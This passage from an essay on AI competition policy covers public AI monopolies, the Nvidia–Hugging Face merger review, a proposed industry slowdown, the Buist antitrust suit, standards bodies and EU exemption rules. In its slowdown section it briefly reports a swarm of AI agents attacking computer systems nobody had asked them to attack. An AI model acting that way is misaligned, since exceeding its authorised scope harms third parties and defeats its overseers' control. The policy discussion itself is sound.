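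The dilemma is milder for the hospitals. A diagnostic model that finds more tumours is both safer and better at its job, so the incumbent gives up little performance for safety. A looser standard would not help a newcomer much and would mostly expose patients to a worse model. Safety and usefulness conflict more often in a general model that screens out dangerous requests, so a looser standard would make entry much easier but also more dangerous.

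The cost of making a model safe is separate from the cost of proving that it is safe. A regulator could hold every diagnostic model to the same miss rate and pay for a newcomer's tests out of public funds, which would remove the $30 million disadvantage without lowering the standard. The regulator could also limit a newcomer to two hospitals until enough results were available. Neither measure would supply the extra training data a newcomer needs to meet the same standard, so the hospitals might still need to pool their scans.

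### One public developer

The most drastic option is for one government, or several together, to build the most capable models and forbid everyone else from doing so. Amodei does not propose this, but he thinks AI may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that stronger measures than his may then be necessary.

A public developer would have no shareholders to satisfy and could count patients' losses in full when deciding how much to spend on safety. It could keep the most dangerous models in a few well-guarded data centres. It would also end the race between companies that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, at least within one country.

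If other countries kept racing, however, the benefit could be small. When no team knows how capable any team is, and capability matters moderately (μ = 1), five companies that consider a rival's victory half as bad as a disaster (*e* = 0.5) face a 60% risk of disaster. Under the same conditions, two national projects that consider each other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1) would still face a 50% risk. These numbers are illustrative, but turning commercial rivals into military ones could undo most of the gain from having fewer teams.

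The government would have to detect anyone else training a powerful model. A few companies make and own most of the chips needed for this, which makes detection easier. But if training methods keep improving, developers will need fewer chips to reach the same level, and hidden projects will be harder to find. Open-weight models that people have already downloaded would also remain in use.

A public monopoly would remove the outside comparison that helps people judge whether a developer is careful enough. If one of five diagnostic models misses 1% of tumours and the rest miss 2%, the other four developers can evidently do better. If there is only one model and it misses 2%, nobody knows whether its developer was careless or 2% is the best anyone can do. A public project could set up competing teams, but the same leaders would choose the teams' budgets and see their results first, and might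 not want to publish embarrassing results.

The government would also be regulating itself. A regulator can threaten to suspend a private company's model, but a minister who has spent billions on the only model will be reluctant to suspend it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so the bill's controls might not apply to a public project.

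The concentration of state power is a more serious objection. Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse. Private developers can refuse to take part, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department, but a public project lacks that independence. Amodei concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. Sacks, who disagrees with Amodei about much else, also says that AI is "too powerful to centralize".

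An international project would reduce some of these dangers, because no single government could give it orders. It could also promise every member access. Britain had reason to want such a promise after the US government restricted foreigners' access to Fable 5 in June. Kahn reports that the British government began to study how losing American models would harm the country. The project's members would still have to agree on where to put the data centres, who could use the models for defence, and what would happen if the host country seized them. Amodei prefers a coalition of democracies that share chips and coordinate their safety rules while each keeps control of its own affairs.

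A government can also own a developer without banning private ones. If a public body trained a second diagnostic model on the hospitals' pooled scans, patients would gain a fallback, and the regulator would have another miss rate to compare with the private model's. The second model would cost the public money even in years when nothing went wrong, and the public body would need an inspector from outside the government department that funded it.

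## Using competition law

Competition law lets a government limit a firm's control over a technology without owning a developer or writing safety rules. It can stop one firm from taking over a technology, such as by blocking its purchase of its last rival. But the same law can stop rivals from agreeing to be more careful, because it treats most agreements to hold back a product as a harm to customers. Both issues arose in September 2026, when Nvidia confirmed it was buying the main site for sharing open models, and leaders of four AI companies publicly supported slowing down.

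### Mergers, access and break-ups

In the United States, companies must tell the government about most large acquisitions and wait while it examines them. If the Department of Justice or the Federal Trade Commission objects, it has to persuade a court to block the deal. The European Commission can prohibit a merger without going to court, and companies that disagree have to appeal. Authorities in both places can also approve a deal subject to conditions. If the owner of the diagnostic model tried to buy the only other firm with a comparable one, merger review could preserve the hospitals' alternative.

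US law allows a firm to have a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep one by excluding rivals. A firm that wins all its customers by making the best model has therefore not broken the law. If it instead excluded rivals, perhaps by making hospitals sign exclusive contracts, a court could order it to stop, to deal with its rivals, or to split up.

American judges are reluctant to order a firm to deal with its rivals. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court warned that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest, and that courts are bad at setting prices and terms. European law goes further. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that Google could break the law by refusing to make an electric-car charging app work with Android Auto, a platform it had built for other companies' apps. The Court accepted that a real threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal. The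 owner of a safety-critical model would surely use that argument, so a competition authority would need engineers who could test the claim.

Separation is the most drastic order, and the best-known example is AT&T, which gave up its local telephone companies in 1984. If the owner of the diagnostic model also owned one of the ten vendors, separating the two businesses would remove the owner's motive to favour that vendor, but all ten would still depend on one model. A court could instead divide the model business and give each half a copy of the weights. The hospitals would immediately have two suppliers, but both suppliers' models would have the same faults, and Tsoy's model suggests that the split would not increase spending on safety.

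These cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. The judge decided on remedies in September 2025, when he ordered Google to share some search data with rivals but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Five years is a long time in AI, so merger review is the most useful of these tools because it takes place before the damage is done.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

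Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). Nvidia is buying the site for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face barely changes the concentration index, because Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face mainly distributes models. When companies in different layers merge, a competition authority asks whether the buyer could use its new business to hurt rivals in its old one, and whether it would gain by doing so. The price suggests that Nvidia could gain. It is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's reported revenue of about $150 million a year, and Techzine expects it to look for ways to recoup that money.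 If steering developers towards Nvidia's chips brought in an extra $1 billion of sales, half of it profit, the $500 million profit would be more than three times Hugging Face's annual revenue.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to everyone. "Nvidia compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face," he wrote, according to DW. In *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, MLex expects the promise to become the central issue in the antitrust reviews.

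Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its pledge, since developers might leave a site that favoured one chipmaker. But it could follow the pledge as written and still steer developers towards its own chips, for instance by listing models tuned for them first or by adding new features for them months before supporting other chips. Axios also raises the concern that Nvidia will see which models are trending and which datasets its customers download. Nvidia also invests in AI developers, so it could benefit from that information, and the pledge would not prevent this.

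Authorities have reason to distrust promises companies make to get a merger approved. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, it told the EU that it would not match the two services' user accounts, and two years later it did. Fortune (2021) puts the fine at $122 million, less than 1% of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. Nvidia offered to preserve open licensing when it tried to buy the chip designer Arm, but the Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it in February 2022.

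The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Reuters (Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Reuters relied on two unnamed people, and CNBC confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions (EconoTimes (2026), *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals*). The Department has also been investigating Nvidia's wider practices for years (Hess (2026), *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). The inquiry could end in a lawsuit, conditions on the purchase, or no action.

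The deal may not automatically trigger an EU review, because the EU's thresholds depend on turnover rather than price. The main test requires at least two of the companies to have EU turnover above €250 million each, which is more than Hugging Face earns worldwide. An alternative test requires €100 million each, plus minimum amounts in at least three member states. Hugging Face could meet that test only if it earned most of its revenue in the EU.

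The Commission can still review a smaller deal if a member state with the power to examine it refers it to the Commission. Nvidia needed EU approval to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up, for about $700 million, although that deal was not automatically subject to review either (PYMNTS). Italy had referred it, and the Commission approved it without conditions in December 2024.

If an authority accepts Nvidia's pledge, it should turn the pledge into verifiable conditions. It could require Nvidia to release new features to all chipmakers on the same day and to keep data about rivals' models away from its sales staff, and it could appoint an outside monitor. Control of the site also affects safety, because whoever runs it decides which uploads to scan for malicious code and which models to remove. Nvidia could afford to do this better than Hugging Face could alone. A vendor that builds on an open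 model can protect itself cheaply by keeping its own copy of the weights and a record of the exact version.

### Does a loss of safety count?

Competition authorities can treat a loss of quality as a harm, and safety is often part of quality. In 2017 the European Commission made DuPont sell much of its pesticide business before merging with Dow, partly because the merger would have weakened the companies' incentive to develop new pesticides, including safer ones. Hospitals could make a similar argument against a merger between two diagnostic AI firms that compete to miss fewer tumours, because losing that competition would hurt buyers even if prices stayed the same.

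Authorities have even acted when much of the harm fell on people who had not bought the product. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the agreement. In 1969 the US Justice Department brought a similar case against American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. Neither authority had to put a value on the health of people who breathed the exhaust, because the offence was the agreement not to compete on better technology.

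It is harder for competition authorities to treat a loss of safety as a harm when customers would welcome it. Suppose two companies sell models to biology laboratories, and the one with stricter screening blocks 5% of harmless requests while the other blocks 1%. If they merge and keep the looser filter, customers are happier and pay the same price. Authorities using an ordinary merger analysis might even find an improvement, although the public is in more danger.

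Companies also have trouble using safety as a defence. American engineers once had a professional rule against competing on price, which they justified by saying cheap engineering was dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition might be bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 2015 a federal appeals court made an Idaho hospital system undo its purchase of a doctors' practice, although the trial judge had believed the merger would improve care. A firm that asked to buy its last rival to end a dangerous race would therefore have a weak case in the United States, as would rivals that agreed to slow down.

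### A proposal to slow down

By June 2026, Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, and the lawyer Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

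He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

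Amodei knew that the second step was legally difficult. He wrote that the government did not need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A waiver for conversations would not necessarily cover an agreement to slow down, which carries more legal risk.

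His rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and committed his company to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path and linked it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On 14 September Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

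Some people who wanted slower progress did not want these companies to arrange it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objected to the industry policing itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on the speed of progress tends to preserve the companies' current ranking, which benefits the leader most.

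### The Buist lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes their claim that the four companies agreed to restrain the quality of competing products, which would break Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements between competitors. The plaintiffs want an injunction and triple damages.

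The price of a subscription has not gone up, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so an agreement to slow those improvements gives them less for the same money. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, and slower progress makes it worth $2 less than it would have been under competition. Over a year, 10 million subscribers would lose $240 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $720 million. The $2 figure is hard to estimate because it depends on what competition would have produced.

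Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew the plan was legally risky, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is not a promise to slow down, and the step Altman accepted was to admit evaluators, which does not restrain anyone's progress. The plaintiffs' better evidence concerns the discussions behind the essay. They allege that company representatives had met regularly since July, when executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement about competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies have a good defence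 if those meetings were about testing, but if they discussed how fast to train models or when to release them, the 1978 engineers' case suggests that good intentions will not help much.

The plaintiffs also admit in their complaint that the alleged agreement has not yet affected any product, because models take months to develop. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after the essay, which does not help their case. In another subscriber suit, a California federal judge recently dismissed ChatGPT users' antitrust claim that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

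By 3 October all four companies had been served with the complaint, but none had responded. Their answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December. The court has not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all subscribers.

### Agreeing on a standard instead

Hovenkamp thinks courts are unlikely to uphold a bare agreement to restrain innovation, though a serious enough threat might change their minds. The companies exist to make profits, so they would choose the most profitable rate of progress, which is almost certainly much lower than the best rate for everyone else.

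A standards body has a much better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge. The Supreme Court first approved standard setting by competitors in 1925, in a case about maple flooring. It became very suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s, but courts now judge a genuine standard by its effects. A challenger must show that the group has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. In the leading case, which involved commercial refrigerators, the court upheld the standard because it gave manufacturers reasonable requirements to meet before selling their products and gave states a basis for their own rules.

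Members of such a body can agree not to use or deploy a product the body has found unsafe. That could delay a release as much as a pause would, but a company that does better work can release sooner. Suppose diagnostic firms agree to sell only models that miss at most 2% of tumours in an independent test. One firm's model passes in March and another's in July, and each firm can start selling when its model passes. If they had agreed to wait until July, the first firm would have had no reason to hurry its safety work.

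The table applies this distinction to five possible agreements between AI developers. The last column is a rough guide, because no court has ruled on any of these agreements in the AI industry.

| Agreement | Can a firm get ahead by being safer? | Likely result in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and failures | Yes | Usually lawful, if they leave out prices and product plans |
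| Use the same safety test | Yes | Usually lawful, if the process is fair |
| Release only models that pass the test | Yes, by passing sooner | Depends on how reasonable the test is |
| Train nothing above a certain size for a year | No | Hard to defend |
| Release nothing before a certain date | No | Hard to defend |

Hovenkamp's proposal has three practical problems. Standards bodies can be as slow as the legislatures he wants to avoid, as the failed table-saw test showed. Members can abuse the process, as happened in the steel-conduit and boiler cases. A standards body also binds only its members. Insurers can extend its reach by refusing to cover products that fail its standards, and hospitals can refuse to buy them, but neither has much influence over a foreign developer that gives its model weights away.

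### Who could grant a waiver

The Justice Department can tell companies by letter, in advance, that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan. Such a letter would not have prevented *Buist*, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Informal government approval doesn't guarantee protection either. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that said officials had known about and accepted their scheme to support prices. September's voluntary White House accord has six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). They would therefore be unwise to treat it as permission to coordinate on anything else.

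Only legislation can protect companies from private antitrust lawsuits, and Congress has passed such laws before. In 2015 it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats with one another, but stated that they still could not fix prices or divide up markets. Another law reduces triple damages to single damages for research ventures that register with the government. The Defense Production Act goes furthest, because it lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for carrying out those agreements. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. AI companies could use it only if the president found a direct threat to national defence or preparedness.

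Companies could use any exemption for more than safety. Singh has warned that even Anthropic's Project Glasswing could break antitrust law, and wants regulators to make sure it doesn't become a front for a cartel. The project's partners include direct competitors, who need to discuss flaws in each other's software but not what they plan to charge for security tools. A safe waiver would list the permitted subjects, require a government lawyer to attend, require minutes, and expire after a year or two unless renewed.

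A law that limited the pace of AI development directly would not need a waiver, because a company that obeys a law is not making an agreement with its rivals. The companies could also lobby for it together. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined such legislation in November. It would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Such a law would also bind companies that would never join a voluntary pact.

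### The European rule

EU law makes it easier to justify a safety agreement than US law did for the engineers. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave real competition in the market. Companies normally must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, though the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions.

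The condition about consumers is the difficult one because many of the people an AI safety agreement protects are not customers. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors address a similar problem for environmental agreements. Under the guidelines, benefits to the wider public count if the product's buyers largely belong to the group that benefits. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air. By analogy, chatbot users also depend on the power stations and hospitals that a dangerous model could help somebody attack. The argument is harder to make for the diagnostic model because its buyers are hospitals, although they buy it for their patients.

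An outright freeze might still fail the last two conditions. If a common test would protect the public just as well as a year-long freeze, the freeze restricts competition more than necessary.

### Cooperation or monopoly

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that a sole owner and a group of cooperating rivals can both take more time over safety, because neither has to fear that a competitor will release first. This is simpler for the sole owner, which needs no negotiations or waiver and has no partners to monitor for cheating.

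Cheating is the main weakness of cooperation. Suppose four companies agree to a six-month pause, and each month's lead over the others is worth $500 million. A company that secretly kept working would gain $3 billion. If embedded evaluators exposed it after a month and the others resumed at once, it would gain only $500 million and lose its reputation. This is why Amodei calls evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment. The evaluators would have to observe training as well as examine finished models, and be free to report what they found.

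Outside developers limit both approaches, because a sole owner would face the same competition from them as leaders who paused. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind. If its developers kept up their pace while the leaders paused, they would catch up halfway through the pause. They might slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' models and published methods, but no one should count on a full year.

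Cooperation is better than a monopoly when something goes wrong, because the hospitals would still have other suppliers to switch to. A bad agreement can also be ended quickly, whereas breaking up a monopoly could take years. But these advantages depend on keeping the agreement narrow. If the companies also agreed on prices or divided up the hospitals, patients would have the drawbacks of a monopoly without its simplicity.

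For the diagnostic model, suppliers could agree through a standards body on one independent test and promise not to sell a version that fails it. Each would still set its own prices and release dates. The hospitals can start sooner, because any one of them can already refuse to buy an untested model. If all 100 want to act together, they should ask a lawyer first, because hospitals also compete with one another. An agreement on how to test the model would be much safer legally than one on what to pay for it.
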